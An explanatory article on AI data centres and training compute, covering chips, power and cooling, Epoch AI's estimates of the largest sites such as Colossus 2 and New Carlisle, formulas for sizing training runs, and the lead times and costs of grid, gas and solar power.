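# Computing infrastructure and AI model development: what data centres make possible and what they limit

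## What AI computing infrastructure consists of

AI computing infrastructure is the hardware, buildings and electricity supply that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres, which are buildings full of processors made for the arithmetic of neural networks, with the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the time to build one of them, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at around two years and the cost at around $32 billion. A company therefore has to choose its sites, power supply and chips well before it knows which models it will want to train, and those choices limit what its researchers can try later.

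The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Few owners publish chip counts, so outsiders depend heavily on its estimates.

### From chip to data centre

The smallest unit is the AI chip. The main kinds in American data centres are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each chip performs many multiplications and additions at once and has its own fast memory for intermediate results and the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Only a few factories can make these parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, it planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, while customers were still asking for more. Memory is also in short supply. Lennart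 Heim, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that memory makers want to expand but lack the clean-room space.

A server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors (CPUs), which feed them data, and with further memory and network connections. These other components add to the server's power demand. Epoch AI calculates that a server built around Nvidia's GB200 processors needs 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone.

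AI servers stand in racks that are difficult to cool. Nvidia's NVL72 rack packs 72 GPUs into a cabinet a little over two metres tall, so close together that they can exchange data very fast. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data centre without AI, and fans cannot remove that much heat. Operators instead run a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. An older building may therefore have free floor space but still be unable to take modern AI racks. Amazon is a partial exception because it still cools many of its sites with air, but Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks grow denser.

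A cluster is a set of racks networked closely enough to work on one job. Its switches, cables and management machines raise the power demand by about another 14%. Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that all chips must exchange results before any can take the next step, so one broken chip or slow link can leave thousands of others waiting. Installation also takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of hardware and its first paid use. By late 2025, the company had cut this to weeks.

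The data centre adds the building, the cooling equipment outside it, a substation that connects it to the grid, and backup generators. Access to electricity usually determines where it can be built. It can also determine when a site opens, since companies that cannot wait for the grid want their own gas turbines, and Heim noted that turbine makers had gone a decade without growth before AI companies began placing orders. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks, about twice the $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

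### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used for comparison, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at peak speed would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations.

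In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic. These figures are double the speeds that apply to most uses. Epoch AI halves them, so comparing its numbers with a vendor's requires halving the vendor's sparsity figures too.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes it possible to add up fleets of very different chips, but it measures only arithmetic speed. Two sites with equal totals may have very different memory and networks, so the work they can do may differ considerably.

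IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. One example is the first cluster at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites SpaceX's stock-market filing for the cluster's roughly 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts (MW), and interprets the 210 MW as the power of the servers. Adding 14% for the rest of the computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power. The power of the whole facility is the IT power multiplied by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by about 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, the cluster would need about 335 MW.

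In announcements, a "gigawatt campus" often means a gigawatt for the whole facility, and often a capacity that the company plans to reach years later. With an overhead factor of 1.4, a full gigawatt leaves about 714 MW for computing equipment, of which around 410 MW goes to the GPUs.

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. If 100,000 H100s do as much useful arithmetic as 40,000 would at full speed, utilisation is 40%. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, other chips or repairs. Utilisation is easily confused with a data centre's average power draw, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity. Chips still draw power while they wait, so power draw can be high even when utilisation is low.

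### Three kinds of work

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Developers split the data, and normally the model too, across many chips. At each step, every chip processes its share, calculates how the parameters should change, and exchanges the results with the others. The arithmetic is dense and regular, which suits AI chips well. The exchange puts a heavy load on the network because it involves the whole cluster at every step. Training also needs a lot of memory, because it stores several numbers for each parameter (its value, its latest correction, and running averages of earlier corrections) as well as many intermediate results.

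Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, uses the hardware differently from training. A language model typically writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the parameters in use from memory again. They do little arithmetic on each number they read, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can respond, and a chip with a high FLOP figure may spend much of its time waiting for data. Operators partly reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but every open conversation takes up memory of its own.

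Inference places more local demands on the network. A copy of the model may need all the chips in a server or a rack, but it needs no connection to other copies, so a company can spread inference over many separate sites. Those sites can also be far from users. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Heim pointed out that inference peaks when users are awake, whereas training is continuous. A fleet large enough for the afternoon peak therefore has spare chips at night.

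Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also involves inference. The model produces attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program. A scorer grades them, perhaps by running the program on ordinary CPUs, and a training step adjusts the model towards the better attempts. Some chips run inference while others do the training, and after each update the new parameters must be sent from the training chips to the inference chips. Attempts can take anywhere from seconds to hours, so chips that finish early stand idle unless the developer lets them continue with slightly outdated parameters. A cluster designed purely for pre-training can do this work, though its designers would probably have chosen a different balance of memory, CPUs and network had they planned for it.

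As far as Epoch AI knows, most training runs by frontier developers (companies that train models near the limit of current capability) use 8-bit numbers, while inference more likely uses shorter ones, such as 4-bit integers. The H100-equivalent is based on 8-bit speed, so it is a better guide to training than to inference.

### Owners and users

The company that trains models in a data centre often doesn't own the chips. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google and Meta own most of the hardware they use, although Meta has begun to rent as well. SpaceXAI owns its large sites and rents out part of them, including all of the older Colossus 1, which Anthropic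 has leased.

Ownership is a poor guide to how much computing capacity a developer can use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but it says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) directly estimates how much capacity developers use. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The range for Google DeepMind is 1 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not be ahead of it.

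Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at that time. The rest went to other model developers, to recommendation systems, and to models for images, biology or robotics. The split between owner and user makes a site harder to assess from outside. Satellite images show the building, but the contract that determines who uses it, and how much of it, is often secret.

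### The largest sites

For most of November 2026, the largest AI data centre by power and the largest by computing capacity were different sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

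This is because the two sites use different chips. New Carlisle runs on Trainium2, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) equates the nearly 500,000 chips running there in October 2025 with 300,000 H100s, or 0.6 each. Each GB200 processor at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The GB200 also draws more power than Trainium2, but the gap in power is smaller than the gap in computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets about 50% more capacity from each megawatt than New Carlisle does.

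Then, on 27 November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100-equivalents, having concluded that the site held about 475,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and not 330,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists the change as a revision, separately from progress in construction. Colossus 2 has led both rankings since. Further down they still disagree, as Epoch AI's figures at the end of November show (the last column divides capacity by power):

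| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

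I

t would be unwise to build much on who comes first by power. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2. Estimates of computing capacity carry an additional risk, because for most sites Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip from what the owner is known to buy. In early November it changed its view of the chips in a Huawei data centre at Wuhu, in China. The power estimate hardly moved, from 199 to 197 MW, while the estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

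Such errors are small compared with the growth since 2024. In August 2024 the largest single site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 the next month, New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached about 760,000 in May 2026. Colossus 2 then passed a million. Epoch AI estimates from these records that the size of the largest site grows 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. When it varied the dates and sizes at random to allow for errors, most of the results were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

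Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the growth rate at 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every ten months. Better chips explain most of the difference between the two rates. Colossus 1 opened with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 now has 1,180.

It is unclear whether the pace will hold. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected computing capacity to return to its trend around the end of that year, but the record sites it projected for 2028 had only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI called this weak evidence of a slowdown, which is reasonable because the trend is based on six records. It has since raised its projection for one of those sites, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana,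 from 1,632 to 2,064 MW.

These records also describe sites, which may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres), even if no network connects them. The owner may divide a site among several customers, or one customer may run many jobs there at once. A single training run at Colossus 2 could therefore use at most the site's 1.48 million H100-equivalents, and the largest run is probably much smaller because three companies share the site.

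## Estimating which models a cluster can train

Two short formulas are enough to estimate the largest model a cluster can train. One gives the compute the cluster can deliver, the other gives the compute needed to train a model, and setting them equal gives the model's size. An outsider's estimate is unlikely to be accurate to better than a factor of two, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation and often the number of chips.

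### The two formulas

The compute available is:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. With 16-bit numbers the chip manages half of that, about 990 trillion. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic deliver:

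100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A planner who starts from a budget can replace the first two terms with dollars and speed per dollar. In estimating what a national AI project could train in 100 days, Epoch AI put the H100 at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 100,000 H100s cost about $4.5 billion.

The compute that pre-training needs is roughly:

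6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more. The total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out attention, the arithmetic in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, so it underestimates the compute needed to train on very long documents.

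The same compute can pay for a small model trained on a lot of text or a large model trained on less. A common starting point is 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the compute needed is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², and N is the square root of the compute divided by 120. The table applies this to the 100,000 H100s and to Colossus 2, on the generous assumption that the whole site works on one model:

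| | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 (1.475 million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Parameters | 1.7 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 34 trillion | 130 trillion |

Colossus 2 has about 15 times as much compute as the smaller cluster, but its model is less than four times as large, because the extra compute has to cover more text as well as more parameters. Since model size grows with the square root of compute, it is also less sensitive to errors in the compute estimate. If utilisation is 30% instead of 40%, compute falls by a quarter but the number of parameters falls by only 13%.

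A utilisation of 40% looks slightly cautious for 16-bit pre-training, judging by two estimates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, about what 100,000 H100s provide in 100 days, and that the run cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Its estimate of the compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, implies a utilisation of 57% against the chip's 16-bit peak, or 29% against its 8-bit peak. Both the hours and the FLOP come from vague statements by xAI, so this check is loose. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month in 16-bit arithmetic. The site then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a utilisation of about half.

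A large rise in utilisation is not a safe assumption for planning. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and the true trend could be flat.

### Why developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the combination that predicted text best for a given amount of compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300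 billion tokens. At the time, the finding was a reason to train smaller models on more text.

Developers have since gone much further in that direction, because the rule accounts only for the compute used in training. Pre-training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and serving the model takes about 2 for each token it reads or writes. Once users have put more than three times as many tokens through a model as it saw in pre-training, serving it has taken more compute than pre-training it. A developer that halves the number of parameters and doubles the text uses the same compute for pre-training and half as much for each token served. The model is a little worse than the best one the cluster could have produced, but for a popular product the compute saved in serving usually justifies that.

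Epoch AI's compute estimates, combined with the parameter counts in model names, give the ratios of training tokens to parameters that developers use. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The same calculation for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gives 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. Llama 2-7B, a small model, had already reached nearly 290 tokens per parameter in 2023.

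Memory is a further reason to keep models small. At one byte per parameter, the 6.5-trillion-parameter model from the table would fill 6.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would need more than 80 H100s, before storing anything about a user's conversation. These hardware needs can also raise the price for customers. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, reports that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the listed prices for GPT-4o. The notes attribute the difference to the model's size, which is plausible, although prices include a margin and are only indirect evidence of cost.

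### Whether there is enough text

The 100,000-H100 cluster needs 34 trillion tokens, which is an obtainable amount. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B used about 36 trillion, going by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. The 130 trillion for Colossus 2 are harder to find. In the 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate already adjusts for low-quality text and for training on the same text several times. A 20-to-1 run at Colossus 2 would therefore need nearly half of that stock, or more than all of it at the low end of the range.

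The text runs out sooner at the ratios developers prefer. With 250 tokens per parameter, 100 days of training on Colossus 2 would suit a model with 1.8 trillion parameters trained on 460 trillion tokens. Limiting the text to 36 trillion tokens and using the remaining compute for more parameters would produce a model with 23 trillion parameters, which would be extremely expensive to serve. For a cluster this large, the pre-training formula still gives the correct amount of available compute, but it no longer describes a model a company would want to build.

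Developers can add images, video and text generated by other models to their training data. They can also train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. A dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) of the same total size would have needed nearly 11 times as much compute to train on the same text. The inactive parameters still store what the model has learned, so a developer can get more out of a fixed amount of text without a matching rise in the compute needed for training or serving, although all the parameters still have to fit in memory.

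The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guide to such models. Qwen3-235B-A22B was trained on about 1,650 tokens per active parameter, or 155 per total parameter, so applying the rule to its active parameters would underestimate the amount of training text by a factor of about 80.

Mixture-of-experts models get more out of a limited supply of text, but they do not put more of a large cluster's compute to use. Reinforcement learning can use that compute because the model generates its own training material. Each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate, and about 6 more if the developer trains on it. The main limit is the supply of suitable tasks with reliable ways of scoring the answers, which someone has to design.

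According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which is all the training that follows it. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could have been matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

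Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, each increase would take a substantial share of the cluster, and growth would have to slow to the pace at which the company adds chips.

Reinforcement learning makes the second formula less useful for outside estimates. Outsiders can sometimes find or guess the number of tokens in a pre-training dataset, but they can hardly ever do the same for the number of attempts a model made at its tasks.

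### How long a run can last

A developer can get more compute by training for longer, and developers have done so. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Most of the rest came from using more chips, and a smaller part came from faster chips.

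Lengthening a training run helps only up to a point, because the developer commits itself to the methods and chips available at the start, while competitors can wait and begin with better ones. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing speed per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which together give a 4.05-fold improvement. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a run of L years has to start L years before that date, so its value is proportional to L ÷ 4.05ᴸ. This is largest when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, the figure Epoch AI reports.

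The curve is fairly flat near its top. By the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94% of the best possible value and a 100-day run 71%, so a developer loses little by stopping well short of the limit and can release its product earlier. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Because the rates of progress are uncertain, the optimum could be anywhere between 6 and 14 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the optimal length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. It also points out that a developer can add new chips to a run that has already started, which makes a long run less of a commitment. But a longer run also has to survive more hardware failures.

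Extending the training run at Colossus 2 from 100 to 270 days would raise its compute from 5 × 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Older estimates often assume runs this long. In a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI considered runs of two to nine months and concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Comparing those figures with a 100-day estimate requires adjusting for run length.

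### Why number format matters

The number format can change an estimate as much as the length of the run. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits the move to shorter formats with an eightfold improvement over ten years, compared with twelvefold from more efficient hardware.

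Since most frontier developers probably train in 8-bit arithmetic, the figures in the table could be up to twice as high: 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 100,000 H100s and 10²⁸ for Colossus 2. At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the compute makes the models 1.4 times as large. The full doubling is unlikely. Short numbers introduce rounding errors, so developers keep the more sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats. The network is also no faster, so chips that finish their arithmetic sooner spend more of their time waiting for it. Utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is therefore lower, as the two figures for Grok 4 illustrate.

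H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed. Halving that speed gives the 16-bit speed for recent Nvidia chips, including those at Colossus 2, but the ratio may differ for other manufacturers' chips.

### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show what these amounts of compute have meant so far. The last two columns give the time each run would take at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

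| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | On 100,000 H100s | On all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 10 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 day | 1.6 hours |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 102 days | 7 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 61 days | 4 days |
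| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146 days | 10 days |

In a summary still on its website in September 2026, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but companies have probably completed larger ones since. The summary also lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, although Colossus 2 had overtaken it in computing capacity by then. It puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. If training runs had grown at that rate since Grok 4, the largest would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, as much as Colossus 2 could deliver in 100 days if it did nothing else. It is not publicly known whether any company has trained a model on that scale.

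The compute estimates are most reliable when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, and less reliable when they depend on the number of chips and the length of the run. When a developer publishes neither pair of figures, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a range from 1.1 to 5. In the list where it describes the method, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the figure in the table.

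### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The largest runs have not always produced the best models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend, which would take the 100,000 H100s about 290 days. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

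GPT-4.5 had disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes the company found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. By then, extra compute improved models more when used for new post-training methods than for more pre-training. That explains why OpenAI focused on post-training, but it could still have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or used them on a smaller model until the total compute matched GPT-4.5's.

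Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI lacked the time and means to do as much post-training on a larger model. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because it has to attempt its tasks repeatedly. It also requires good training tasks, which take time to make. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Lower serving costs may also have mattered, though Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller, cheaper one. Epoch AI is inferring all of this from outside OpenAI, but the explanation fits GPT-4.5's prices and how soon GPT-5 followed.

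Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so GPT-5's smaller final training run does not necessarily mean that OpenAI needed fewer chips. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute had grown quickly from a small base and could not keep growing at that rate, and because OpenAI was adding a lot of capacity. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the forecast is hard to check without a reliable figure for their training compute.

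A cluster's capacity is an upper limit on the final training run. A company may stay far below that limit because it has run short of training tasks or time.

### Common errors in reading announcements

Many estimates are wrong because they start from the wrong number of chips. One frequent mistake is to count planned power as working chips. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will eventually have 5.2 million H100-equivalents, which the formula converts to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives January 2028 as the expected opening date for even the first phase. The number of chips also depends on whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only IT equipment. At Colossus 2's current ratio of capacity to power, a gigawatt of facility power supports about 840,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigawatt of IT power supports 1.2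 million.

Even at a working site, capacity may change during a training run. Epoch AI's August 2026 timeline for Colossus 2 lists 556,000 H100-equivalents running in early April and 1,112,000 in mid-June. A 100-day run that began on 6 April and used every new chip as it arrived would have averaged about 720,000. An estimate of its total compute based on the number at the end of the run would be more than 50% too high.

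An estimate should also treat a campus as one cluster only if there is evidence that a network joins its clusters. A run using only the first cluster at Colossus 2, which has about 110,000 GB200 processors, would get 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is enough for 2.8 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 6.5 trillion for the whole site. Training across clusters is possible but takes extra engineering. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, has said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it on several.

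Finally, a company rarely gives all its chips to one model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. The three companies at Colossus 2 have not made public how they divide the site. A single run using a third of the chips for 100 days would get 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still more than three times the estimate for Grok 4.

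## Building capacity: lead times and advance commitments

A company that decides to build a large data centre usually waits two to five years to run its first training job there, depending mostly on how it gets electricity. Demand for its models can change several times over in that period, so it has to commit money on forecasts that may be badly wrong.

### From decision to first training job

The table gives typical times for an American site. Those for electricity are the assumptions of a study described below.

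| Step | Typical time | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Too variable for a useful average | Zoning, air permits, objections from residents |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | Queues, new lines and substations |
| Or: own gas plant | About 4 years | Turbine deliveries |
| Or: own solar panels and batteries | About 2 years | Land, long cloudy spells |
| Buildings and cooling | About 2 years for a site like Abilene | Transformers, switchgear, electricians |
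| Chips | Ordered 12–18 months ahead | Packaging and memory |
| Installation and testing | Weeks to 3 months | Faulty parts, network problems |

Most of these steps overlap, so the slowest one determines the opening date. If a developer has to wait four years for a grid connection, it can start the buildings in the second year and order chips in the third. If it builds its own solar plant instead, it has to start the buildings almost at once and order the chips within the first year.

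A grid connection is slow because the utility first studies whether its lines, substations and power plants can carry the new load, then builds whatever is missing. Large data centres also bring an unfamiliar risk that many will disconnect at once. In 2024, around 60 data centres in Virginia, using 1,500 MW between them, did so and left the grid with a sudden surplus of power (ThinkTennessee, 2026). ThinkTennessee also reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public utility that supplies Memphis, had requests from data centres for 11,000 MW in July 2025, five times what its existing data centres used.

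Part of such a queue is probably speculative, because a developer can apply in several places for a project it will build only once. Texas is considering rules to remove these applications. According to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design*, developers would have to prove that they own the land, have the money and have ordered the equipment with the longest lead times, and they might have to pay a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, which would discourage a speculator but is very little for a company planning to spend tens of billions on the site.

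### Grid, gas or solar power

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley compared these sources of electricity in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, November 2026). They calculated the hourly demand, including cooling for the local weather, of a data centre with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 places across the continental United States. Its peak demand is about 131 MW. For each place, they then searched for the cheapest design of each off-grid option that would meet demand in at least 99% of hours, and compared these designs with a grid connection. The off-grid options were a gas plant with diesel backup and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One version uses alternating current, as the grid does. The other distributes direct current, which solar panels, batteries and chips all use, so it needs no inverters.

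The unusual part of the method is how it treats waiting. The researchers counted every hour before the power arrives as lost compute, valued at $2.40 per GPU, the market rent of an H100:

adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost compute) ÷ electricity delivered

The analysis discounts both costs and electricity at 7% a year. The grid is usually the cheapest option if the cost of lost compute is ignored. Including that cost makes direct-current solar cheapest in 85% of places and the grid in the other 15%, with gas almost never cheapest. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in only about 55% of places, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

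Waiting weighs heavily in their figures because 100,000 GPUs earn about $175 million a month at $2.40 an hour. The servers use about 0.8 terawatt-hours a year before cooling. In West Texas the solar system delivers electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents from the grid in Houston, which adds about $170 million a year. A year of the more expensive electricity therefore costs about as much as one month of waiting. But the extra cost continues for the 25-year life of the panels, so being ready slightly sooner than the grid isn't enough to justify solar. In East Texas, where a grid connection takes three years and power is cheap, the grid is still the better choice.

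Raising the reliability of a data centre's power supply from 90% to 99% of hours is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in compute, and solar plants can do it for less in all but one of the American climate zones. Raising it to 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere. A training site can do without some of the backup equipment that a bank's data centre would need if its training jobs can stop and restart.

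For a company that plans its purchases well, the calculation probably overstates the cost of waiting, because it values the lost hours at the full rent, as if the chips were sitting idle. A developer that expects to wait four years for the grid wouldn't buy the chips until the third year, and would save their cost in the meantime. At about $45,000 per H100, spread over five years, that saving is roughly $1 an hour, so the net loss is about $1.40. In the calculation, the median value at which solar and the grid break even is $1.61 per GPU-hour, so at $1.40 the grid would beat solar in more than half of the places.

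Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a minimum, since a company that would earn less than that from its own work should rent out its chips instead. An hour of chip time is probably worth much more to a frontier developer that is turning customers away, so the case for speed still holds after the correction, though it may not for a government or university cluster.

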